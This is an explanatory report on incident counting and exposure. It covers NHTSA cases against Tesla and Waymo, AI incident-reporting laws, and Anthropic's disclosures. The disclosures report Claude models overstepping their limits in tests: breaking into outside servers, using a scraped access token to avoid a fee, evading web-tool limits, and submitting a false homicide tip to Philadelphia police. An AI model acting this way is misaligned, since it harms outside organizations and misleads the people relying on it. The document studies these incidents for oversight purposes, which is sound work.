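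The supplemental review had found 216 crashes of the same three types in about a year, or 18 a month, compared with 20 between the recall and late April, or between four and five a month. This large apparent improvement is uncertain because Tesla installed the update gradually, NHTSA's count was preliminary, and the public had no mileage for cars with and without the update.

A pattern of avoidable crashes can establish a defect, but showing that a remedy made them rarer requires a crash rate, which depends on mileage. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) therefore required Tesla to provide miles driven with and without Autopilot in use, by month from January 2021 and by week after the recall. For the later period, Tesla had to separate Autopilot miles in cars with the remedy from those in cars without it. The Order does not require such exposure data.

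The weekly figures would let NHTSA compare updated and non-updated cars over the same period, which it hadn't done in its 2017 Autosteer analysis. But the number of non-updated cars shrank quickly. Tesla had updated 1.82 million cars by its first quarterly report and 2,007,492, or 98.8%, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That percentage measures how many cars have the remedy, not whether the remedy works. As of late 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query or published a finding.

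### FSD in poor visibility and at red lights

NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes. In March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was looking at six more that might be related.

FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla's software is supposed to warn the driver when conditions such as sun glare or dust impair the cameras' view. In the nine crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

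Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to underreporting for part of the period. This problem would remove crashes only from the FSD count, whereas a lost signal can affect both kinds of driving. If Tesla labelled those crashes as manual, they would also make manual driving look worse. It isn't known whether the problem affected Tesla's published tables. The Dutch audit may have corrected some errors in the 2025 data.

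NHTSA opened another preliminary evaluation in October 2025, after reports that FSD had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. The evaluation covered 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on red and hit another vehicle. Some owners complained that Tesla had not fixed the problem or even acknowledged it.

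### Waymo's recalls

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars after it had driven cars past stopped school buses. A change in how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour had caused it to treat the car as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. There were no collisions, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), although police issued 12 citations. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

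Another recall followed a single event, which was enough to reveal a fault but not to estimate a rate. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in anyway. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate. Four days later it decided to recall all 3,791 affected cars, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

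Problems in freeway construction zones have been harder to fix. Waymo's cars entered closed areas six times in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. A passenger said one car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June and finished installing new software on June 29, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

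Waymo again recorded closed-lane incidents that autumn, eight between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. California then barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls on November 20. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the company's whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One recall was for driving in closed lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed the second problem before filing, but it was still working on the first and had stopped using freeways nationwide.

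The June remedy clearly didn't eliminate the problem. Judging whether it made such entries rarer requires knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

### Where the cases came from

| Case | What brought it to light | Known events at the start |
|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility, 2024 | Company crash reports under the Order | 4 crashes |
| FSD traffic violations, 2025 | Crash reports and owners' complaints, with pressure from senators | 58 reports, 14 crashes |
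| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring, by its own account | 1 bus passed, no crash |
| Waymo hitting a child, January 2026 | Waymo contacted NHTSA | 1 crash |
| Waymo and floodwater, April 2026 | Event reported by Waymo in its recall filing | 1 event |
| Tesla hitting a Texas house, June 2026 | Crash widely seen on door-camera video | 1 fatal crash |
| Tesla robotaxis in school zones, October 2026 | Petition with three video links | No crashes |

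Voluntary notice worked well in the child's case. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency about the crash on the day it happened, five days before it filed its required report.

The school-zone petition covers about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis that allegedly exceeded the speed limit. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, so the Order would not have required Tesla to report anything. For dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, the agency depends on witnesses, police and whatever companies choose to disclose.

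Video can draw attention to a crash without showing what caused it. In June 2026, a Model 3 hit a house near Houston and killed a woman inside. Claims Journal's *Deadly Tesla Crash Spurs Investigation by US Auto Safety Agency* (2026) reports that the driver told authorities he had been using driver assistance, and that NHTSA opened a special crash investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

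### Tesla's objections

Tesla's main objection to judging Autopilot by its crashes is that doing so ignores the crashes Autopilot prevents. In its December 2023 reply to a Washington Post article, Tesla wrote that accounts of individual crashes are no substitute for "billions of miles of data" and called withholding its safety systems from more people "morally indefensible".

Autopilot could prevent many crashes and still have a defect, just as airbags save many lives but carmakers have to recall the ones that rupture. Suppose a group of drivers would have 100 crashes a year without a driver-assistance system and has 60 with it, but 20 of those 60 happen because the system lets people stop watching the road. The company would be right that the system prevents 40 crashes a year, and the regulator would still be right to demand a better attention check, which could prevent up to 20 more.

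The objection matters more when regulators choose a remedy. If constant warnings annoyed drivers so much that they stopped using the system, some of the 40 prevented crashes could happen after all. NHTSA gave no estimate of that risk when it closed the Autopilot case. An estimate would require a reliable figure for how many crashes Autopilot prevents, which Tesla's published rates don't provide.

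Tesla also argues that the driver is responsible at all times. It says the driver in the Florida crash that the Post's article focuses on was holding down the accelerator to go 60 mph in a 45 mph zone, and that the car had warned him that cruise control would not brake. That is a good defence in his case, but much less convincing for the drivers who had their hands on the wheel when they hit emergency vehicles, most of whom had received no warning until the last minute.

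## Incident-reporting rules for general AI systems in 2026

NHTSA opened its investigation into FSD in poor visibility because the Order had required Tesla to report the crashes. No US agency has a comparable standing order for chatbots or software agents. California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws, and the EU's AI Act includes incident-reporting rules.

### The state laws and the EU's AI Act

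California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Small frontier developers must report too, but the fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

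New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It borrows some of California's definitions but cuts the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In Illinois, SB 315 also allows 72 hours, counted from when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

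The EU's AI Act sets two incident-reporting duties. One applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The other applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The high-risk duty was due to start in August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

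| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU, high-risk systems | EU, largest general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025; EU fines possible from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
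| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 if critical infrastructure fails | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | National market surveillance authority | European AI Office |
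| Publication | Yearly anonymized summary from 2027 | Yearly report | Anonymized summary from 2028 | None required | None required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Usage figures | No | No | No | No | No |

Lawyers don't quite agree on when the Illinois law takes effect. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* gives January 2027 as the start date for most of the law, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as delaying both incident reports and published safety frameworks until 2028.

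The bottom row of the table matters most for calculating an incident rate. According to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack, a California report must contain four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. As with the Order, the state therefore can't tell whether reports are rising because models are less safe or just because they are used more. The EU considers a model's number of registered users when deciding whether it poses systemic risk, but doesn't ask for that number in incident reports.

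Illinois requires independent audits, which the other states do not. From 2028, an auditor must check each large developer every year and describe any departure from the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who finds an unreported incident in a company's logs would presumably have to mention it. It is less clear how much of the audit the public will see. Skadden expects developers to publish a redacted copy with a summary, while Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a "high-level summary".

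No regulator appears to have published incident figures under these laws. California exempts individual reports from its public records act but can share them with legislators and other agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The state's first yearly summary is due in 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois must leave out from what it publishes anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

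Federal rules could eventually replace some state incident-reporting rules. New York's new AI office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for these reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Illinois has a similar procedure.

### What counts as an incident

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
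- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done something specific, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that all three states exclude harm from information that was already public.

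Most everyday harms fall outside this definition. If a chatbot's medical advice kills one patient, the developer has nothing to report in California unless the death also counts as a loss of control. If the same advice kills 60 people in 60 separate conversations, the total is above the threshold, but the deaths did not come from a single incident. If a software agent wipes a firm's customer records, the loss is reportable only if it reaches a billion dollars. The theft of a model's weights is not reportable until someone gets hurt. That seems an odd rule, since by then a report has lost much of its value as a warning.

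The Illinois law covers unauthorized access to weights, loss of control, and incidents that signal a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*.

The EU's definition is broader. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One patient's death would qualify, but the duty to report applies only to high-risk systems and the largest models, so the death might not be reportable if the chatbot ran on a smaller model. Close calls don't qualify, because the harm has to have happened.

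All these deadlines start when the company knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore comply while reporting very little, as can a carmaker under the Order if its cars don't send it crash data.

### Public records built from news stories

For broader coverage, researchers rely mostly on voluntary records, including two that depend heavily on the press. The OECD, an organization of mainly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to find and classify news articles about AI harms. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and its editors decide which ones qualify and group those about the same event under one entry.

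The OECD has also tried to standardize what people record. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria, such as the type and severity of the harm. Using the framework is voluntary, but seven of the criteria are mandatory for those who do. If governments adopted it, they could compare descriptions of incidents, but it wouldn't reveal incidents that nobody noticed or show how much the AI systems were used.

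An event reaches a press-based record only if someone notices the harm, connects it to AI and persuades a journalist to cover it. This favors incidents that involve famous companies, dramatic failures or victims who sue. The record is likely to miss a loan application wrongly rejected by an algorithm, because the applicant may never learn that software was involved. Journalists also favor novelty. Chatbots that invented legal cases made headlines at first, but new instances probably won't once they are familiar, so press coverage could fall while a problem becomes more common.

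The formula for crash reports under the Order also gives a database's yearly count, $N$, if press coverage takes the place of a company's detection coverage:

$$N = r \times u \times p$$

where $r$ is the true rate of incidents per unit of use, $u$ is the amount of use, and $p$ is the share of incidents that the press covers and the database picks up. Here is an invented chatbot over two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
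|---|---|---|
| Conversations (billions) | 1 | 3 |
| Serious incidents per billion conversations | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share that reaches the database | 2% | 5% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 90 |

The recorded count rises by a factor of 4.5 while the chatbot gets 40% safer per conversation. With other numbers, the count could fall while the chatbot got worse. A rising count can't show whether the rate of harm went up. It is still useful, because each of the 90 documented failures is a chance to learn what goes wrong, and more people were harmed in the second year (1,800 against 1,000).

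### Anthropic's search of its own logs

Companies can search their own records for incidents that journalists can't find. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this and published several accounts of the results.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three outside organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts (logs of individual test runs) from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a batch of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

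Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The two searches show how much the choice of exposure matters:

$$\frac{141{,}000}{3} = 47{,}000 \text{ transcripts per incident}, \qquad \frac{481 \text{ million}}{4} \approx 120 \text{ million}$$

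The second figure looks more than 2,500 times as good as the first, even though Claude behaved no better, because the larger set of transcripts includes a vast number with no sign that Claude was online. In those, it had little opportunity to break into anything.

In a third case, the rate was far higher. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 35%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The count and denominator are both clear, but the rate describes one model doing one exercise without safeguards and can't be applied to ordinary use. The nine runs also seem to fall outside California's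 definition, unless someone was injured or the model deceived Anthropic in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

### The October report

On October 9, Anthropic published a further set of cases, which it considered much less severe. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's web tool. The report gives examples rather than a count of how often such actions occur.

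Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) summarizes several incidents. In one, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, had the script return its own code, found a flaw in that code, and ran commands on the server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

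Anthropic named none of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But a State Department official told Axios that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them.

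### The false tip in Philadelphia

The best-documented case began at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on the Philadelphia police department's site for tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, claiming to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the tip.

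According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model had instructions never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but it had no instruction against submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and stopped the test the same day. It had been reviewing old transcripts since July but had started with the cybersecurity tests and left "lower-risk" ones like this until last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That order was sensible, but it left the supposedly safer tests unreviewed for longest.

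It took another nine days to tell the police, who date the call to October 7. In its report, Anthropic gives October 8, when the two sides met, and says it shared the finding as soon as it completed its technical review. The police department had not known about the tip for 81 days because its system had marked the notification email as spam and no detective saw it.

The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". It said its own procedures had limited the damage, since officers treat tips as leads to check rather than as facts, but that it was no less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, quotes the department's demand that the company strengthen its safeguards so that such incidents can't affect city systems "without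 the city's knowledge".

In Anthropic's view, Claude "appears to have only been producing example content". The company attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that a model which can't finish a task works around the obstacle instead of stopping. This explains the university server case well, but it fits the false tip less well, because nothing was blocking Claude there and it had made up the task itself.

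Anthropic also said the cases had minimal real-world impact. Novaknown seems right to object that in Philadelphia a spam filter kept the impact small, not anything the company had built. A similar tip that reached a detective could have wasted days of work or pointed toward an innocent person.

None of the laws in the table would clearly have required Anthropic to report the tip, because nobody was hurt and Claude deceived the police rather than its developer. Even under a law that covered it, the 72 days before discovery would not have counted toward the reporting deadline. A report nine days after discovery would have met California's deadline but missed those of New York and Illinois.

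The case also shows the limits of databases built from news stories. Between July and September, they could not have included the tip because nobody had yet noticed the copies in the police tip records and Anthropic's logs. Reporters covered it widely in October.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It moved some tests offline, stopped others, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the company was changing its training to make the behavior less likely. Anthropic acknowledged that training alone isn't yet enough.

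Anthropic also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the October report. The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. Safeguards can miss cases that look different. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier classifier that stops a model when it tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets online. That classifier might not trigger if the test is supposed to use the web and the model submits an ordinary form.

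### The White House demand

On the day of the October report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the task force didn't explain in its statement how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company might face.

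The statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but did not define "incident". A company therefore has to guess whether it must "immediately" report a single mistaken form submission, and the government would find it hard to prove a violation. The demand as worded goes much further than any of the state laws, but it may add little in practice unless an agency turns it into a rule with a definition, a deadline and a place to send reports.

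### How wide should the rules be?

The best argument for narrow rules is that broad ones would produce too many reports. NHTSA assumes two hours of work for each crash report, which is manageable for an industry that files several thousand a year. Suppose an AI company handles a billion conversations a day and one in a million causes some reportable harm. The company would have to file 1,000 reports a day, which would take 2,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 250 people. Regulators would be overwhelmed and might miss an important report. A high threshold keeps the number of reports small enough to read. But this is only an argument against writing a full report on every minor harm, and companies could still count those harms.

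Security is another good reason to limit what is published about an incident. A detailed public account of how Claude got into a university's server could help someone else do the same before the university fixed the vulnerability. Anthropic's handling of these cases suggests a reasonable compromise, since it told the affected agencies and the White House which systems were involved without making that information public. A company can withhold such details from the public and still report them to a regulator.

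Trade secrets are a weaker reason for confidentiality. A description of an unusual failure might reveal something about how a company trains or tests its models, but a competitor would probably learn little from the number of false forms an agent submitted. Tesla's redactions show how broadly a company can claim confidentiality when the rules allow it.

The argument for wider rules is that the narrow ones will probably collect few reports. Incidents that kill dozens of people or cost a billion dollars will probably be rare, so a state could go years without receiving a report under that part of its definition. In the meantime, it would learn nothing about whether the danger was growing. NHTSA began looking at Autopilot after eleven collisions at emergency scenes, without waiting for a crash that killed 50 people, and Waymo recalled its whole fleet after one empty car drove into floodwater.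 When a software agent gets around a fee or submits a form by mistake, that may be an early sign of a failure that later does real damage.

Leaving smaller cases to voluntary disclosure also rewards the companies that disclose least. According to a report in The Verge that Bot Mutiny cites, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Anyone counting published incidents that summer would have found more for Anthropic than for Google, partly because Anthropic had searched its logs and published what it found. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, called Anthropic's October disclosure encouraging but said it underlined the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

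## What an AI incident report should count, and per what

The car disputes turned on a fairly short list of measurement faults, and nearly all of them have a counterpart in AI incident reporting:

| Fault | Where it appeared | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides count different events | Tesla's airbag crashes against police-reported or tow-away crashes nationally | One firm counts only completed harms, another adds blocked attempts |
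| No exposure data | Crash reports under the Order | Incident totals without usage |
| Exposure missing on one side | NHTSA's 40% figure for Autosteer | Usage logs that start later than the incident records |
| Easier conditions than the baseline's | Autopilot on highways | Agents get routine tasks and people keep the awkward ones |
| Unclear control at the time | Tesla's five-second rule against the Order's 30 seconds | A person approves, edits or takes over an agent's work |
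| Unequal detection | Ford's reliance on others to report a fatal crash | Firms that monitor little of their use |
| A sign of severity that depends on company practice | Tows of undamaged driverless cars | Automatic shutdowns by a cautious operator |
| A definition that changes partway | Tesla's 2023 revision and the Order's 2025 revision | A new classifier that flags different conversations |
| Several records of one event | 1,692 federal reports covering 977 incidents | Developer, customer and victim all file reports |
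| An account that leaves out the main fact | Cruise's reports on the dragged pedestrian | An agent's summary of its own work |
| Too few events | Waymo's record on deaths | Rare catastrophes |

### Why general AI systems are harder to measure

Chatbots and software agents have no equivalent of miles driven or of the police reports behind human crash rates, so researchers use proxies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* adjusted deepfake incident counts for how widely the tools had spread. It used the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and gave older bookmarks less weight. Bookmarks measure interest in the tools, not how many deepfakes people made with them.

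Press coverage is a poor substitute for official records. The same paper compared self-driving entries in the AI Incident Database month by month with the collision reports that California requires. The correlation was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Self-driving cars attract far more reporters than most software does, so the match is probably no better for chatbots.

Many AI harms are also slow or private. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, concludes that reporting favors "acute, legally actionable, and media-legible events". Companies also can't see some of the harms their systems contribute to. If one firm's agent passes a malicious instruction to another firm's agent, the first firm won't observe what the second agent does with it (*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, 2025).

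Finally, one model may write poems, answer medical questions and pay invoices. Its overall incident rate is an average across these uses, so the rate can fall simply because more people ask for poems.

### What counts as one incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Existing databases don't settle the question. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that some entries in the AI Incident Database cover hundreds of harmful events and others just one. The database's editors have a category for repeats, the "variant", which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) defines as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one. Grouping repeats this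 way keeps a catalog tidy, but anyone calculating an incident rate has to count each of them.

A workable rule is to count one incident for each harmful outcome to one person or organization from one task or one user's series of conversations. Incidents with the same cause would share an identifying number, so readers could see the totals for both incidents and causes. The 20 visa applications that Claude submitted to the State Department would then count as two to 20 incidents, depending on how many separate tasks produced them, but they might all share a single cause.

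Grouping incidents by cause also matters for judging severity. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour at the peak. The images met the threshold only when they were assessed as a group.

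### Severity levels and near misses

Severity ratings should depend on facts that a reporter can record by ticking a box, because written accounts leave things out. Jang looked at 112 crashes in which companies had ticked the box for an airbag deployment, and at least 20 of the written accounts didn't mention the airbag.

Gomez and colleagues use a five-level scale. Mass deepfakes and psychological harm never scored above level 3 in any single category, because the scale had no good measure of distress or lost dignity. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on technology failures at banks as a better model, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. The scale below draws on those thresholds and California's definition of a catastrophe, and the other cut-offs are illustrative. An incident reaches a level if it meets any one of that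 level's triggers.

| Level | Harm to people | Harm to property, data or services |
|---|---|---|
| 1: minor | Someone has to correct false information about themselves | Someone has to undo or disregard an unauthorized action |
| 2: moderate | Someone seeks medical or crisis help | A loss above $1,000, or a leak of private data |
| 3: serious | A hospital admits someone | A loss above $100,000, 100,000 people affected, or 24 hours of disruption |
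| 4: severe | Someone dies or is permanently injured | A loss above $10 million |
| 5: catastrophic | More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries | Damage above $1 billion |

Seeking help is an imperfect sign of distress, but a reporter can check it. Gomez and colleagues would also raise the severity level when the victim is a child or has a mental illness. A separate field for vulnerability would keep that information without making the levels harder to compare.

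An incident report should count near misses separately from harms. Suppose a firm installs a filter that stops half of its agents' unauthorized payments. Harms fall by half and near misses rise by the same number, so a combined total would show no improvement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI, has this problem because its incident index mixes harms with near misses. It compares that index with an index of usage and concludes that usage is growing substantially faster. The report has only three annual data points, so it calls its conclusion directional.

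The near-miss class needs a limit, or firms could report every refused request. A near miss should count only if the system attempted a harmful action or made one possible, and something other than the system's refusal prevented the harm. Firms should report whether a technical control, a person or luck prevented it. In one of the ten test cases, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The leak was a moderate incident, but criminals could have done far more harm with the tokens, and a near-miss entry would record that potential harm.

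### Attribution and time windows

People often approve an agent's actions or step in partway, and researchers have reason to be selective about such cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew on 3,754 records in two incident databases and included only harms that arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That scope suits a study of interaction, but a safety record has to include other harms too.

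The simplest fair rule is to count every incident in which the AI's output or action was part of the chain of events, and to record who was in control. The AI may have acted alone, advised a person who acted, or taken an action that a person approved. A person may also have taken over from the AI, or deliberately used it to cause harm. If an agent proposes deleting 400 files and an employee clicks "approve" two seconds later, the incident still counts and is recorded as an approved action. Excluding it would let a firm improve its record by adding approval prompts that nobody reads.

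After a person takes over from an AI agent, incidents should still count until the task is finished or someone has repaired the damage. A fixed limit of five or 30 seconds makes no sense for an agent, because an employee may spend a week fixing its mistakes and make new ones while doing so.

Incident counts also need a time limit for discovery. In the public-health study, self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database. A new model therefore looks safer than an old one because there has been less time to notice its failures. Suppose people discover 40% of incidents within 30 days and 90% within a year. A month-old model would appear 56% safer than an equally risky year-old one. Firms can avoid this by publishing the number of incidents found within 30 days, 90 days and a year of the event, and comparing models at the same age. The report template by Sidhu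 and colleagues already includes the start and detection dates, and whether each is known, estimated or unknown.

Here is how these rules handle three cases:

| | Chatbot harm | Unauthorized action | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A chatbot encourages a user's suicidal plans for six weeks, and a hospital admits the user (invented) | Claude submits a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police | A state-backed group uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage |
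| Count | One | One | One per organization broken into, with a shared cause number |
| Severity | 3 | 1, since nobody acted on the tip | At least 2 if private data leaked |
| Near miss instead if | A filter withholds the replies | A filter blocks the form | Anthropic closes the accounts before any break-in |
| Control | AI advised, person acted | AI acted alone | Person set out to cause harm |
| Period covered | First harmful reply to recovery | Submission until the police know to disregard it | First attempt until the group loses access |
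| Discovery | Counts in the one-year figure if the family reports it after eight months | Counts in the 90-day figure, after 72 days | Depends on when Anthropic or a victim notices |

The rules work best for the false tip, which was one act with a clear time and a single actor. The chatbot case is harder because often nobody can say whether the injury would have happened anyway. Gomez and colleagues call such widespread harms "standing conditions", since they have no clear start or end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The chatbot may have had nothing to do with most of these cases, so they shouldn't be counted as 500,000 incidents. Gomez and colleagues suggest handling such harms as banks handle fraud, by tracking the rate continuously and raising an alarm when it exceeds an agreed level. For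 a chatbot, that could mean checking a random sample of sensitive conversations for harmful replies, as well as counting known injuries.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". An analyst using their method has to state who or what is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period.

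They try this on US conversations in which people seek support about suicide or self-harm. They estimate 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. In about 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively, the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it:

$$\frac{2.4}{4} = 60\% \quad\text{in 2024}, \qquad \frac{4}{12} \approx 33\% \quad\text{in 2025}$$

The number of harmful replies rose by two-thirds, while their rate fell by nearly half. The AI Incident Database had two matching cases for 2024, which shows how few of these replies reach the press.

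The estimates are shaky, though. OpenAI published the share of bad replies for "challenging" conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to all self-harm conversations on every company's chatbot. The absolute numbers are therefore probably too high, and the falling rate mostly reflects OpenAI's assessment of its own newer models. The conclusion that use rose while the rate fell has a weight of only 59% in Mengesha and colleagues' own simulation.

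An agent's failure rate also depends on how often it encounters hazards. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted hazards in agents' tasks and recorded whether each agent read them. When the hazard was a malicious instruction, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B went wrong in 10% of all runs, but in 22% of those in which it read the instruction. An agent that opens fewer emails will fall for fewer malicious instructions, even if it is no better at recognizing them.

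No single unit suits every incident:

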